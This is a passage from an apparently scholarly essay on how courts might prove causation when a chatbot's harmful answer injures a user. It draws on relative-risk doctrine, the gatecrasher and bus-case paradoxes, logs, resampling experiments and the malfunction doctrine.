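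Schachtman Law, a blog by a lawyer who defends such cases, replies that claimants bear the burden of proof, and that researchers can calculate the relative risk for the relevant subgroup if there is serious evidence of such an effect. That is a fair answer to a claimant who merely mentions the possibility, but it does not justify the Ninth Circuit's remark about disproving causation, because a relative risk of 1.8 is compatible with a probability of causation well above 50%.

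Courts have also limited the rule themselves. The *Daubert* decision allows a claimant to combine a relative risk below 2 with other evidence. Its example is a smoker who doesn't drink, in a study where smoking raises a risk by a factor of 1.5 and drinking by 1.8. Comparing only non-drinkers might show that smoking more than doubles the risk for people like her. In a 2002 decision about radiation from the Hanford nuclear site, the Ninth Circuit refused to require a doubled risk, because scientists already knew that radiation could cause the claimants' illnesses. A chatbot's ability to produce dangerous answers is usually even easier to prove, so the Hanford case seems the closer precedent.

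### Gatecrashers and an unidentified bus

Some people object to deciding an individual case on a percentage alone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the standard example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid, and there are no ticket stubs. The organizer sues a random spectator. The probability that this person did not pay is 50.1%, which seems to satisfy the balance of probabilities, yet almost everyone thinks the organizer should lose. Otherwise the organizer could sue all 1,000 spectators and collect from every one of them, including the 499 who paid.

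The highest court in Massachusetts had faced a similar problem in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). A bus forced Betty Smith's car into a parked car at night, and she could not identify the bus. Rapid Transit was the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street. The court accepted that the odds perhaps favored Smith but held that this was not enough, because the bus could have belonged to someone else. A user who remembers only that "an AI app" recommended a dangerous dose would be in the same position, even if one company had 80% of the market.

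Philosophers and lawyers have offered several replies:

- *Missing evidence.* David Kaye argued in 1979 that the true probability is lower than 50.1%, because the organizer's failure to produce anything better is itself a reason for doubt. On this view the result should depend on why the evidence is missing. A user who deleted the conversation is in a weaker position than one whose conversation the company deleted.
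- *A link to the individual.* Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a verdict needs evidence with a causal connection to what this defendant did. The count of ticket sales would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid.
- *Incentives.* Enoch, Spectre and Fisher pointed out in 2012 that if courts relied on the count alone, paying would not protect anyone from a lawsuit, so the law would give spectators no reason to pay.
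- *Acceptance.* Others think that courts should follow the odds, because this minimizes mistakes. If 50 people received harmful answers from the unfiltered chatbot, ruling for all of them is wrong about 20 times, and ruling against all of them is wrong about 30 times.

The incentive argument is much weaker against a developer than against a spectator, because the relative risk depends on what the developer did. Restoring the filter would lower it to 1 and end the liability. The missing-evidence argument seems the most useful for a court, because chatbots usually leave records.

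A deeper objection is that a percentage for a group gives no information about any one member of it. Green and colleagues illustrate this with a container in which 60% of the balls are blue. A frequentist statistician accepts the 60% but will not say that a ball already drawn and hidden behind a screen has a 60% probability of being blue, because it either is blue or isn't. Courts cannot be so strict, since every civil verdict is a judgment of probability about a single past event.

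### What a log changes

Nobody can watch a drug act on an embryo, so the Bendectin plaintiffs had to rely on statistics for every step of proving causation. With an AI system, a log of its outputs removes much of the uncertainty about cause. Green and colleagues describe signature diseases, such as asbestosis, which have only one cause, so the diagnosis is enough to establish it. Similarly, an authenticated harmful answer is enough to establish which system produced it.

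The injury that follows usually has many possible causes. *Epidemiological evidence in law* discusses a South Korean Supreme Court ruling that, for diseases with many possible causes, a correlation with a risk factor does not necessarily establish the cause. A claimant with a log that proves what the chatbot wrote may therefore still have to prove that the defect caused the answer and that the answer caused the injury.

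If the defect is the lack of a filter that checks finished answers, an expert can test the first link with almost no statistics by running the filter on the logged answer. If the filter blocks the answer, the probability that the defect let it through rises from 60% to nearly 100%; otherwise it falls to nearly zero. The company could still argue that if the filter had blocked the answer, the user would have rephrased the question and received a harmful answer on the next try.

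If the defect is in the model or its instructions, the expert can give the claimant's conversation, up to the harmful answer, to both the faulty version and the safer one and generate the next answer many times. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers from the faulty version are harmful, compared with 15 of 1,000 from the safer one. The relative risk for this conversation is 20 and the probability of causation is 95%. If the counts were 300 and 290, the probability would be only 3%, whatever the average across all users. Because this evidence concerns the claimant's own conversation, it answers much of Thomson's objection, but it requires the company to have kept both versions.

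The second link depends mainly on ordinary evidence. According to Green and colleagues, courts may not need scientific evidence of causation when the mechanism is well understood or the injury closely follows its cause. A user who writes "OK, taking eight now" and reaches a hospital an hour later has a strong case without a scientific study. A death after months of conversation is harder to attribute to the chatbot, because the log may contain both its encouragement and evidence of a history of depression, a lost job and several referrals to a crisis line.

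### Inferring a defect from one event

Some claimants have a log but no failure rates, for example because the company has retired the model. They may be able to rely on the malfunction doctrine, which lets a court infer a defect from a single incident once the evidence rules out other causes. The EU's new presumption for obvious malfunctions has a similar purpose.

New York's highest court applied the doctrine in *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), after a woman died in a house fire. Her family blamed the refrigerator's wiring, and the defendants blamed a grease fire on the stove. The court let the case go to a jury because the family's experts had given reasons to exclude the stove as the cause. In a chatbot case, the other possible cause is usually the user's own prompts, and a complete log is the best evidence for excluding them.

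A company might answer that its chatbot had worked properly for millions of other people. *Barnish v. KWI Building Co.* (2009), a case about a spark detector that had worked in a factory for about ten years before a fire, gives that argument some support. Pennsylvania's highest court held that a long record of successful use weakens the inference that a product was defective when it was sold. That reasoning suits machines that wear out, but not a model that has had the same one-in-a-million flaw since its release, because such a model will also produce long runs of harmless conversations.

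The company's better argument is that, at a large enough scale, even a sound chatbot will produce some harmful messages. Suppose a sound chatbot urges suicide in one conversation in a billion and a defective one does so in one in a million. Over ten billion conversations, the sound chatbot would send about ten of these messages and the defective one about 10,000. Any recipient could bring a log to court, so at least one such log would almost certainly exist whichever chatbot people had used. In a conversation chosen at random, such a message would be 1,000 times as probable from the defective chatbot, but people who sue are not chosen at random. Unless the law treats any message of this kind as a defect, however rare, the court needs to know how many the chatbot sent.
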